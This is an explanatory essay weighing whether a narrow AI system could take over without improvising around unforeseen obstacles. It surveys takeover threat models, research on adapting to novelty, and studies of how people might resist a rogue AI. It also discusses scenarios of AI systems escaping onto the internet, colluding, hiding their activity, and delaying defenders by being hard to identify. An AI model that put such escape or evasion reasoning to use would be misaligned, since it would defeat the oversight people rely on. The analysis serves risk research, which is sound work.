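# The objection that narrow AI systems cannot improvise around unforeseen obstacles

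## The objection and the words it uses

People who study artificial intelligence have disagreed for decades about whether AI systems could take control of the world from humanity. Some writers argue that an AI system with a single speciality could not do so, however far it outclassed people in that speciality. People would resist, plans would go wrong in ways nobody had predicted, and the system would lack the abilities it needed to recover. On this view, only an AI system with broad abilities could adapt well enough to succeed.

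Programs that play the board game Go show where the intuition comes from. The best ones beat the strongest human players, but they can do nothing if the power fails in the building where they run. Such a program takes a board position as input and outputs a move, and no move can restart a generator, call an electrician or copy the program to a computer elsewhere. Getting better at Go would not help the program, and a weak human player who knew where the fuse box was would cope better.

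### Narrow, general and takeover

A narrow system, in the sense used here, is an AI system that is competent in one domain or a few and cannot learn an unrelated domain unless people rebuild or retrain it. A general system is competent across many unrelated domains and can take on new ones by itself. The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws much the same distinction in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and adds that the two kinds of system differ in predictability. The moves of a top chess program surprise everyone, since anyone who could predict them could also beat it, but the program only plays chess. With a general system, the range of activities can surprise its makers too. Aguirre's example is the language model GPT-4, whose developers trained it to generate text and found that it had picked up many abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Designers cannot easily rule out dangerous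 abilities in a system if they cannot list what it can do.

Narrowness is a matter of degree. Aguirre describes his own categories as points along continuous spectra, and some of his examples show that the boundaries between them are not sharp. He places MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and video games, among the general-purpose systems. By the definition above, each trained MuZero player is narrow, because people have to train a new one for each game. Only the learning method is general. A driverless car is broader than a Go program, since it has to recognise objects, anticipate other drivers and plan a route, but none of these abilities would help it draft a contract. Large language models are towards the general end. Some people call them narrow because their basic training task is just predicting the next word, but Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting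 text well takes many different abilities.

If breadth is a matter of degree, then "a narrow system could not take over" means that a system below some threshold of breadth could not take over. This is very plausible for a Go program, but much less obvious for a system that combines, say, computer security, finance and persuasive writing and cannot learn chemistry.

The word "general" is in dispute. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general, and they want AI research to aim at specialised superhuman performance instead. Their goal is an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, so they are not advocating narrow systems. A system that could do this by itself would be general in the sense used here, even if it held only a few skills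 at any one time. The objection requires only that a takeover demands more breadth than specialised systems have, not that it demands perfect generality.

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of most people. An AI system that blacked out a country for a week would not have taken over, and neither would one that helped a dictator seize power and then kept obeying the dictator. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a rough sketch of how a takeover might happen, while warning that nobody can predict its exact course. A hostile system would plan carefully, gather resources and skills, and gain influence by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking. It would eventually disempower humanity, for example with engineered bioweapons. They expect any such plan to be complex and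 to take a long time. It would draw on psychology, money, computer security and biology, which is why a takeover seems to require broad abilities.

### The argument in four steps

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs as follows.

1. An attempt at takeover meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Getting past those obstacles takes improvising across many domains.
3. Narrow systems cannot improvise across many domains.
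4. Therefore a narrow system cannot take over.

An obstacle is unforeseen, roughly, when neither the system's training nor its designers prepared the system for it. Improvising means finding a new way to the same goal during the attempt, after such an obstacle has blocked the old way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, provided the first premise means that at least one obstacle would stop the attempt, rather than only delay it, if the system did not get past it. The first premise could be false if an attempt were fast enough or well enough prepared to finish before anything unexpected got in its way. The second could be false if the surprises stayed within the system's speciality. In almost every game, a Go program meets board positions that nobody has seen before, and it handles them well. The third is true almost by definition for a system with one domain, but less clearly true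 for a system with several.

The conclusion is also limited to a narrow system acting alone. It does not cover one that has tools, other AI systems as partners, or people working on its behalf.

Most people who find the argument persuasive would probably prefer a weaker claim than "cannot", such as "is very unlikely to". Simple arithmetic gives the weaker claim some support. Aguirre points out, in discussing how reliable people are at ordinary work, that a task of twenty steps needs about 97 percent reliability at each step to come out right even half the time. Similarly, a system with a one-half chance of getting past each of twenty fatal obstacles would get past all of them about once in a million attempts. This assumes that the obstacles are independent and that the system gets a single try at each, and both assumptions can be challenged. But the calculation shows why an objector can grant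 that a narrow system might get lucky once or twice and still think a takeover is out of reach.

### Who relies on the premise

Bengio and his co-authors come closest in the research literature to stating the objection, though they spend most of their paper warning that people could irreversibly lose control of generalist AI agents. Systems that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images already outperform people, and can outperform powerful generalist systems in their own domains, but Bengio and his co-authors think they are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They allow for two exceptions in the same passage. Narrow agents that seek to preserve themselves might collude with agents whose skills complement their own, and a narrow system might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

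Their reasoning differs a little from the numbered argument because it concerns missing knowledge rather than what happens when a plan breaks. Suppose someone gave a narrow system a script for a takeover that covered everything outside its speciality. The system's lack of general knowledge would then matter less, at least at the start. The argument from improvising would still apply, since the script would sooner or later fail to match events and the system could not rewrite it. That argument therefore covers more cases, but it also depends more on how often scripts fail.

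*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts something similar. It treats the risk of losing control of a superhuman self-driving car as negligible because the car's generality is so low.

Some of those who rate the danger from AI highest make the same judgement more dismissively. They grant that people can build narrow systems that do not pursue goals, but reply that such systems will not matter. Presumably they think somebody will also build the other kind, and that the other kind will determine what happens. This position mixes two separate properties, since a system can be narrow and still pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, though it has no way to pursue that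 goal outside the game.

Sceptics about AI catastrophe draw reassurance from a related requirement. They argue that a takeover would demand near-top ability in strategy, persuasion, engineering, computer security and other fields all at once. Developers fix only the flaws that hurt a system in its intended work, and nobody is training a system to conquer the planet, so even a fairly general system would probably be bad at it. The usual reply is that companies do want AI systems that can plan strategy, influence people, protect networks and run large organisations, so ordinary commercial training would develop many of the necessary abilities. This reply seems right about general systems, but it does not address the claim about narrow ones.

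The writer Sarah Constantin, another sceptic, puts more weight on agency than on breadth. In *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, she observes that a chess engine that has learned the game in one format would generally be unable to transfer its knowledge to another. She also argues that pursuing a goal takes causal reasoning about the consequences of one's own actions, and that nobody at the time knew how to build machines that do so coherently and persistently. In a later essay, *Rethinking AI*, she still thought that a system could not robustly protect itself or accumulate resources without a kind of agency that the models of the time lacked. But she wrote that she had seriously underrated the AI industry, which had gone ahead with AI-trained industrial robots she had expected never to appear.

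Both camps therefore accept that a takeover requires breadth, but they combine that premise with different assumptions. People who expect AI systems to remain specialists, or who think the required breadth is so great that no system will reach it soon, find the premise reassuring, while people who look at what the leading companies are building find it alarming. Bengio and colleagues give a technical reason for expecting general systems. They argue that learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to a wide variety of tasks and fields, because knowledge from one field supports reasoning by analogy in another. If they are right, developers who only want a better assistant will tend to produce a broader one. Neither camp's full conclusion follows from the premise alone, however, and even if narrow systems cannot take over, it does not follow that general systems can.

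### Proposals to keep AI narrow

If breadth is necessary for a takeover, then withholding breadth is a safety measure, and several proposals rest at least partly on this idea. Aguirre's is the most developed as policy. He thinks the danger lies in systems that combine high levels of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality, and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and he would keep AI development away from that combination. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run AI systems. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, while developers of more limited systems would have safe harbours, and regulation would grow stricter as systems became more capable. In place of autonomous general systems, Aguirre recommends what he calls Tool AI, which may contain a general-purpose model of roughly human ability alongside narrow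 components, as long as people keep guaranteed control of the whole. His proposal would therefore lose only part of its support if the objection turned out to be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument from a different set of three conditions. They claim that an AI system poses the dangers they describe only if it has goals, enough intelligence, and enough scope for action, and that removing any one of these would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Narrowing a system is a way to limit its intelligence. They suggest using a safe general AI system with no goals of its own to generate artificial training data for one chosen domain, then training a narrow system on that data alone. If developers chose a domain that excluded expertise in persuasion and hacking, the narrow system could be superhuman at its task, with strong assurance that it could not escape control by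 itself. Developers could further restrict what the system can do, for instance to driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues still regard a system with no agency at all as the safest form of AI. Casper and colleagues also include limits on generality among the methods for building safer systems.

Some calls for "tools" are less demanding than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and 904 other people signed it, along with 313 organisations. A general system might in principle meet this demand for control, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory thinks about narrow systems.

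None of these authors treats narrow AI as harmless, and the objection does not depend on it being harmless. Casper and colleagues report steep growth in the misuse of AI, including for "nudification", the production of fake nude images of real people, which does not require a broad system. They also note that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which can behave differently from people. Aguirre expects even well-governed tools to be highly disruptive, with risks of the kind that societies already manage for other powerful technologies. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot eliminate the risks of agency in a narrow agent, but can reduce them enough that operating it might be safe. A person who used a narrow system to design a pathogen could kill a great many people without any AI system gaining control of anything.

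## What counts as an unforeseen obstacle and what counts as improvising

The four-step argument uses "unforeseen" and "improvising" loosely. If "unforeseen" covered every situation new to a system, the third premise would be false, because narrow systems such as Go programs overcome new situations all the time. Counting every way of getting past a difficulty as improvising would mean that a virus could improvise. The argument needs stricter meanings for both words, and how much it proves depends on how they are defined.

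### Unforeseen by whom

A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. The second is much harder to demonstrate, because a developer who expects a difficulty can build in the answer. Suppose a delivery robot drives around a fallen tree. It may have worked out the detour, or its programmers may have written a rule for fallen trees, in which case its success is no evidence of how it would cope with a flooded road.

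An obstacle counts as unforeseen only if it is new by Chollet's stricter standard. A system that plans ahead might still be ready for such an obstacle if it anticipated the difficulty on its own and prepared a fallback before starting. Planning can therefore replace some improvising, but only for difficulties the system has enough information to anticipate.

Chollet also grades generalisation by how far a new situation lies from familiar ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game does not generalise at all, because nothing can be new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, as an image classifier does with photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a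 fully driverless car and a household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he attributed this ability only to humans and possibly some other animals.

These grades do not correspond exactly to the distinction between narrow and general systems. A self-driving car that could handle every situation on the road would generalise broadly but still be narrow, because it could only drive. The objector can therefore defend the claim that narrow systems do not cope with difficulties outside their field, but not the broader claim that they never cope with anything their developers missed.

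How unfamiliar a situation must be to count as new is partly a matter of choice. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) compares a state of the world with every state the system has experienced, using a measure of difference suited to the task, and counts it as novel if even the closest match differs by more than a chosen threshold. It separately measures regret, which is how much worse the system performs than it would have with the best possible action. A small change can cause serious regret even when a large one causes none, and only novelty that causes regret matters for the objection.

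### Surprises within the rules and changes of the rules

A surprise within the rules is an unfamiliar move or situation in a task whose rules and goal stay the same. A change of the rules alters the task's rules, payoffs, available actions or setting. The US military research agency DARPA built its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme around such changes. In the 2019 announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, programme manager Ted Senator imagined someone altering chess mid-game. The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. A club player would notice the change and keep playing, if clumsily, but an ordinary chess engine has no way to represent the larger board.

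In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) study changes of this kind in poker and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to betray each other. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the dilemma, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It can respond to an unfamiliar opponent, however strangely that opponent behaves. But it takes no account of the payoffs, so two tit-for-tat players would go on cooperating even if an experimenter made mutual cooperation the worst outcome for both.

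Tasks outside games have no published rules. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, reports that SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions in an agent's model of the world, including its assumptions about other agents. On that view, the rules of a real task are roughly whatever stayed constant during training. If a bank starts to confirm large transfers by telephone, that is a change of the rules for a system trained on a single fixed procedure, but a surprise within the rules for one trained on many banks with different procedures. Developers can therefore turn some changes of the rules into ordinary surprises by training a system on more varied conditions, which slightly weakens the objection each time.

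The SAIL-ON researchers sorted novelties more finely, into a hierarchy of objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events (*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, 2023). Novel goals matter less here, because a system attempting a takeover keeps the same goal but loses its means of reaching it.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study obstacles closer to those the objection is about. They test language models that carry out computing tasks by typing commands. For each task, they take a solution that works, find an assumption it depends on, and alter the computer so that the assumption fails. For example, a solution might save a file in a certain folder, and the altered computer might block writing to that folder. The instructions and the test of success stay the same, and the model gets no warning.

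### Detecting, characterising and adapting

USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) dates the start of SAIL-ON to November 2019, with work planned until 2023. SAIL-ON split the response to novelty into three stages. The system has to detect that the world has changed, work out what is different, and then adapt what it does. Senator added a fourth stage, in which the system updates its model of the world for next time.

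A system can fail at any of these stages. A Go program fails at the first stage when an opponent bribes the referee, because its only input is the board. Boult and colleagues call a change imperceptible when it does not affect what the system observes, and point out that the system cannot react directly to such a change.

Breadth seems to matter most when the agent characterises the novelty. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines characterising as describing the new thing in terms of what the agent already knows. A driverless car must at least judge where an unknown object on the road is and how it is moving before the car can choose between braking and steering around it. A system that cannot describe the novelty falls back on a default response. The paper concludes that an agent needs a great deal of prior knowledge of the world to characterise novelties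 usefully. This is probably the best reason to think that improvising requires generality, although knowledge of one field may be enough when the novelty belongs to that field.

The results of Singh and colleagues also suggest that characterising an obstacle is a weak spot. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven language models fell from 84 percent to 53 percent after the change. Telling the models what had changed, without advising them how to respond, recovered a substantial part of the loss. Yet the models had often come across evidence of the change themselves. The models that adapted better used that evidence to work out what was wrong and try a new approach, while the weaker ones tended to repeat what had failed and stop early. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a known solution, so the figures measure how well agents cope after a plan breaks, not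 how often plans break.

A system can go through these stages without anyone retraining it. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that learns how a business database behaves by experimenting on it. The agent edits one field of a record and looks for changes it did not make. If changing a quantity also changes a total, it infers a rule linking the two, and it can add, refine or retire rules as the database changes. The language model inside the agent stays fixed, and only the written list of rules changes. The agent's designers knew that some rules would change but not which ones, and they gave it a procedure for finding out. This kind of general preparation blurs the definition of "unforeseen", and it can handle many obstacles within one domain.

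### Improvising and what resembles it

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, formally define something close to improvising, named after a television hero who escaped danger using household objects. They distinguish everything an agent could perceive and do, given its sensors and limbs, from the smaller part it currently knows about. In a MacGyver problem, the agent cannot reach its goal using only what it knows about, but could reach it using the full set. Suppose a robot has to tighten a screw and the screwdriver is missing. No plan built from the actions it knows will work until it discovers that a coin fits the slot. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that an agent can in principle always determine whether it faces such a problem, but that the calculation is intractable in general, so in practice the agent has to explore to find out whether a solution exists.

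Their definition changes what the Go program's power failure shows, because the program has no way to restart a generator. A brilliant general system that could output only Go moves could not restart it either, so the example is not evidence that the program lacks ingenuity. To show that narrow systems cannot improvise, an objector needs cases in which a system had the means to get around an obstacle but failed to see how to use them.

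Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, extend the definition to systems that learn as well as systems that plan. In their account, the agent reaches an impasse, expands the set of states and actions it knows, and finds a solution within that set. Their real-world example is the crew of Apollo 13, who built a makeshift carbon dioxide filter from unconventional materials. The solution need not be original. Using a plastic food box as a soap dish counts if the agent had not known it could do so.

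Some systems get past novelties without any of this, because their policy is robust enough to work unchanged. Boult and colleagues give an example from CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. Their agent chooses each push by simulating what would follow. When they changed the strength of gravity or the length of the pole within reasonable limits, its simulations still used the old values, but it performed just as well because the errors did not affect which push was better. Performance dropped when a steady sideways force on the cart did affect which push was better. A plan for takeover might be robust in the same way to many surprises, which counts against the second premise.

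To an observer, searching through known moves also looks like improvising. Gizzi and colleagues imagine a robot that must leave a room when a box is blocking the exit. If the robot knows that it can push boxes onto empty floor, it finds the solution by ordinary planning. If it must also hold down a switch to keep the lights off, and does not know that a box can do this, it has to discover a new action. The distinction is harder to draw when the known moves are very basic. Anything an agent does on a computer consists of commands, and it may already know each one. A more useful test is whether, after its old plan failed, the agent had to revise its beliefs about what its moves would do. If it did, it improvised, even if it already knew every command.

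Trial and error across many copies can get past an obstacle that defeats every individual copy's plan. If a thousand copies of a program each try a different password, one may get in without any of them having worked anything out. Gizzi and colleagues note that a robot could push its box around until it happened to land on the switch, but that this becomes prohibitively slow as the number of possible situations grows. The method also requires that failures have only minor consequences, so it is much better suited to guessing passwords on a system that never locks anyone out than to bribing generals.

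### Four hard cases

A chess engine is not improvising when it answers a move nobody has played before. The position is new to the engine and its developers, but the developers designed the engine to handle any legal move, and it chooses its reply by searching the legal ones. Its usual method still works, so the new move is not an obstacle in the relevant sense.

A thermostat in a heat wave runs the air conditioning for longer than it ever has. The heat wave is a surprise within the rules, and the thermostat's one policy can handle it. If the air conditioner is too weak, the room overheats, and the thermostat has nothing else to try. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching it on as the temperature fell. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the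 change, so the thermostat together with its designers does adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, whose policy stays frozen after training. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) similarly proposes defining a system as narrow to the extent that people must intervene when its context changes.

A virus can evolve past a vaccine without any virus particle detecting or characterising the obstacle. Copying errors produce variants, and some spread because the vaccine protects less well against them. This large-scale trial and error is a counterexample to the claim that getting past an unforeseen obstacle always takes improvising. It makes evolution one possible route to adaptation without general intelligence, but only where small changes can lead to a solution and most copies can fail without ending the process.

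A burglar who finds the lock changed is the clearest case of improvising, provided he had no backup plan. When his copied key doesn't turn, he realises that the owner has fitted a new lock, so he phones a locksmith and pretends to be a tenant who has lost his keys. He pursues the same goal by a new method, using knowledge of locksmiths and of what strangers will believe, which is unrelated to cutting keys. A lock-picking machine might open a new lock of a familiar type faster than any burglar. But it would be stuck if the owner had fitted a fingerprint reader, whereas the burglar's phone call might still work.

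### Where the objection is strong

The same contrast appears when people defend themselves against a hostile AI system. Suppose a narrow system is superhuman at breaking into computer networks, and the defenders fix the flaw it was using. That is a surprise within the rules, and the system is good at finding other flaws. The objection is weak here, and it gets weaker as the system gets better at breaking into networks.

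Suppose the defenders disconnect their important machines and send instructions by courier. The system may detect only that some addresses have stopped responding. It has no concept of a courier, so it cannot characterise the change, and it knows no action that would reach one. Failure at any one stage would stop it, and here it probably fails at all of them. But not every rule change would defeat a narrow system. Kejriwal and colleagues found that some fixed strategies were surprisingly resilient when the rules of their game changed. The objection is strongest when a change alters which action is best, as the sideways force did in CartPole, and when the consequences of a failed attempt are too serious for the system to keep guessing.

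## Whether a takeover must get past obstacles that nobody foresaw

Nobody has observed an AI system attempting a takeover, so the first premise of the objection is a prediction that cannot be checked by counting the obstacles in past attempts. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), most writing about human extinction from AI is vague, and there are few step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their current abilities to a catastrophe. The evidence therefore consists of general reasoning about long plans, studies of how people could resist, and scenarios in which an AI system avoids most of the resistance.

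### Why long plans meet surprises

One argument for the premise is that the world is too large and disorderly to plan for completely in advance. A complete plan would need a response to every possible result of every step. If each step could turn out in ten ways, a plan of twenty steps would have 10^20 branches, far too many to write down. Preparing for them all would also take too much time. A biologist who gets a strange result often has to rethink what is going on, and a planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for every possible result, most of which will never occur. Keeping the planner running to deal with the results that do occur takes far less work. Chess programs work this way, calculating again after each reply because they cannot supply a complete list of winning moves before the game starts.

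The AI safety researchers who make this argument therefore also expect any system that succeeds at long tasks to behave as though it wants something, because it will keep steering towards some target however often its plans fail. If people try to shut it down, they become one more obstacle. The target may also differ from the one its developers had in mind, much as evolution shaped humans to leave descendants, yet humans invented birth control.

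Other researchers reject the second conclusion. A language model asked how to achieve a result will suggest ways around whatever is in the way, and it will do the same for the opposite result, so the user picks the target by writing the prompt. A long project also doesn't require a system that keeps one goal for months. People could ask a system for the best next action whenever something changed. They could also train it on human ratings of an hour's work at a time, so that it aimed only to do work the raters would approve of, even if the whole project took six months. Defenders of the original argument reply that the model, its software and its instructions together still pursue a target. They add that heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward, could produce goals that are harder to see and change than a prompt.

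The critics make a good case about where goals come from, but it does not undermine the first premise, because asking for a new action whenever something changes is itself a way of coping with surprises. The argument has a different weakness. The world is so large that a takeover attempt would almost certainly meet events nobody had planned for, but those events need not fall outside the system's speciality, as the chess example shows.

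### Opponents who look for a weak point

Resistance makes such events much more likely, because opponents can choose the difficulties they create, whereas storms and equipment failures occur regardless of what a system is good at. Suppose the defenders have ten possible countermeasures against a system that specialises in breaking into networks, and only using couriers would defeat it. Defenders who picked one at random would stop it one time in ten, while defenders who knew its weakness would stop it every time. A system's worst gap therefore matters more than its average ability when opponents are informed, though average ability matters most against accidents.

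Defenders usually have to notice an attack, work out who is behind it and learn what the attacker does badly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem at RAND, a US policy research organisation. In each of four runs, a different group of participants played senior officials advising the US president. They first heard about a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces for no known reason.

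The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought the country's existing capabilities were inadequate, and that AI agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to deal with. They also said the government had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing.

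The organisers wrote the AI agents' spread into the story, so the exercise is no evidence that a real system could spread like that. The exercise does suggest that an attacker could delay its opponents considerably just by being hard to identify. A narrow system might do this without improvising, especially if the attack looked like the work of a hostile government.

### What people could do against a hostile AI system

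Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three extreme countermeasures that the United States might be able to take quickly, on its own and with worldwide effect. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulses considerably, and each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. By Vermeer's estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would also wreck power and communication networks that people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers would be likely to mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

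Shutting down the internet would do less damage but would be hard to complete. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored copies of their data would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

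His third option is to release narrow AI tools against the rogue system. Some would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needed, and others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. Tools restricted enough for people to control might be unable to compete with an unrestricted system. The defenders would then have the same difficulty that the objection predicts for a narrow attacker.

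These findings are a reason for pessimism about resisting a broadly capable AI that is already established. They seem to count against the premise, since an attempt that nobody can stop meets no fatal obstacle, but they are much weaker evidence about a narrow AI at an early stage. Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that has already spread around the world or soon will, is deeply integrated with important systems, and can survive without human maintenance. A real system would have to get past many obstacles to reach that position. His doubts about an internet shutdown also depend partly on the AI adapting, for instance by setting up new routes through smaller networks, which a specialist in computer networks might do easily but a specialist in persuasion or biology might not. And he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, the obvious response to a system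 that had not yet spread.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which, by contrast, is optimistic that people can design practical safeguards to protect US infrastructure from attacks, even by a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human). Such safeguards would add obstacles, but an attacker could prepare for any it found out about in advance.

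In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes an earlier study in which he and two colleagues examined whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They judged that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered diseases, or the mass production of unusually powerful greenhouse gases, could in principle kill everyone, but either would be immensely difficult to carry out.

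The disease scenario supports the premise because the attack creates new obstacles as it proceeds. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them while the society it had been relying on collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that to succeed, an AI would have to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and keep operating without human support. The last two look especially hard to script in advance, since they depend on how particular people react and which machines break down.

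Extinction and takeover are different outcomes, however. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already gained control would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a fair criticism of using the difficulty of causing extinction to measure the danger. But the stage before the AI gains control matters most for the premise, because people can still stop it then. Waiting would also expose the AI to more unforeseen obstacles, since it would have to stay in control for centuries.

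### A worked example

A narrow system's chance of success depends on how many obstacles it meets and how many of them fall outside its domain. Suppose a takeover attempt meets 20 obstacles, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of falling outside the system's domain. Suppose also that the system always gets past obstacles within its domain and never gets past any others. It then succeeds only if all 20 are within its domain, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

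Suppose a general system is less brilliant but has a 95 percent chance of clearing any given obstacle. Its chance of clearing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If each failure leaves time for a second try, an obstacle stops the system only when it fails twice, which happens one time in 400, and its overall chance rises to about 95 percent. A second try doesn't help the narrow system, which still can't clear an obstacle foreign to it. But if helpers, most obviously people, can clear four in five of these foreign obstacles, the chance that any given obstacle ends the narrow system's attempt falls from 10 percent to 2 percent.

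| System | Chance of clearing each obstacle | Chance of clearing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, alone | 90% | 12% |
| General, one try at each | 95% | 36% |
| Narrow, with outside help | 98% | 67% |
| General, two tries at each | 99.75% | 95% |

The inputs are invented, and the results are very sensitive to them. If only one obstacle in a hundred were foreign, the narrow system would succeed about 82 percent of the time without help, well ahead of a general system with one try at each obstacle. If three in ten were foreign, it would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. The general system's advantage also comes largely from second tries, so it depends heavily on whether a failed step alerts people.

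The calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent, but foreign obstacles might cluster. Suppose half of all attempts meet no foreign obstacles, while in the other half each obstacle has a one-in-five chance of being foreign. The average is still one in ten, but the narrow system's chance of success rises from 12 to about 51 percent. If opponents instead worked out the system's weakness halfway through and made four in ten of the remaining obstacles foreign, its chance would fall from 12 to about 0.2 percent. Second tries may not be independent of first tries either, since a system that has misunderstood a problem once may well misunderstand it again. If second tries worked only half the time, the general system would succeed about 60 percent of the time rather than 95.

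### A single strike

People cannot resist an attack that is over before they react. The researcher Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls one version of this the classic takeover. An AI system becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, improves itself and escapes onto the internet. It secretly builds influence and resources, then ends human dominance with one strike. If such a strike could work, opponents might put very few obstacles in the way of a takeover attempt.

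But speed helps only in the final stage. Before the strike, the system has to obtain computers, money and weapons, or gain control of someone else's weapons. To do so, it must get past suppliers, banks and security staff, any of whom might do something unexpected. If 18 of the 20 obstacles in the worked example came during the preparations, removing the last two would raise the narrow system's chance of success only from 12 to 15 percent. Secrecy might help more than speed. Opponents who don't know an attempt is under way cannot target its weak points, and a preparatory step that fails unnoticed can often be repeated.

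An unexpected problem would be worst during the strike itself, because the attacker would be relying on an untested plan and would have no second try. Vermeer observes that nobody could learn what a large electromagnetic pulse attack would do without launching one, and an attacker planning any new kind of worldwide strike would have much the same problem. If the strike succeeded, the system would still have to keep power stations running and replace broken hardware without the people who used to do those jobs.

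A narrow system could avoid most of the preparation if people had already built the means of attack and put the system in charge of them. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. A narrow system with the same authority could presumably do so too, perhaps by mistake, and it would not have to improvise. Hundreds of millions of people might die, but the system would not have gained control of anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence that AI could start a disaster is not enough, and that separate arguments are needed to show that the disaster would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that the survivors could never recover.

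### Gradual handover

Scenarios in which nobody attacks challenge the premise more seriously. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions, without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions depend on human labour and thought. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. As AI systems replace workers, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from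 taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments to protect human jobs. People might remain prosperous for much of this time, so the usual economic statistics would give little warning.

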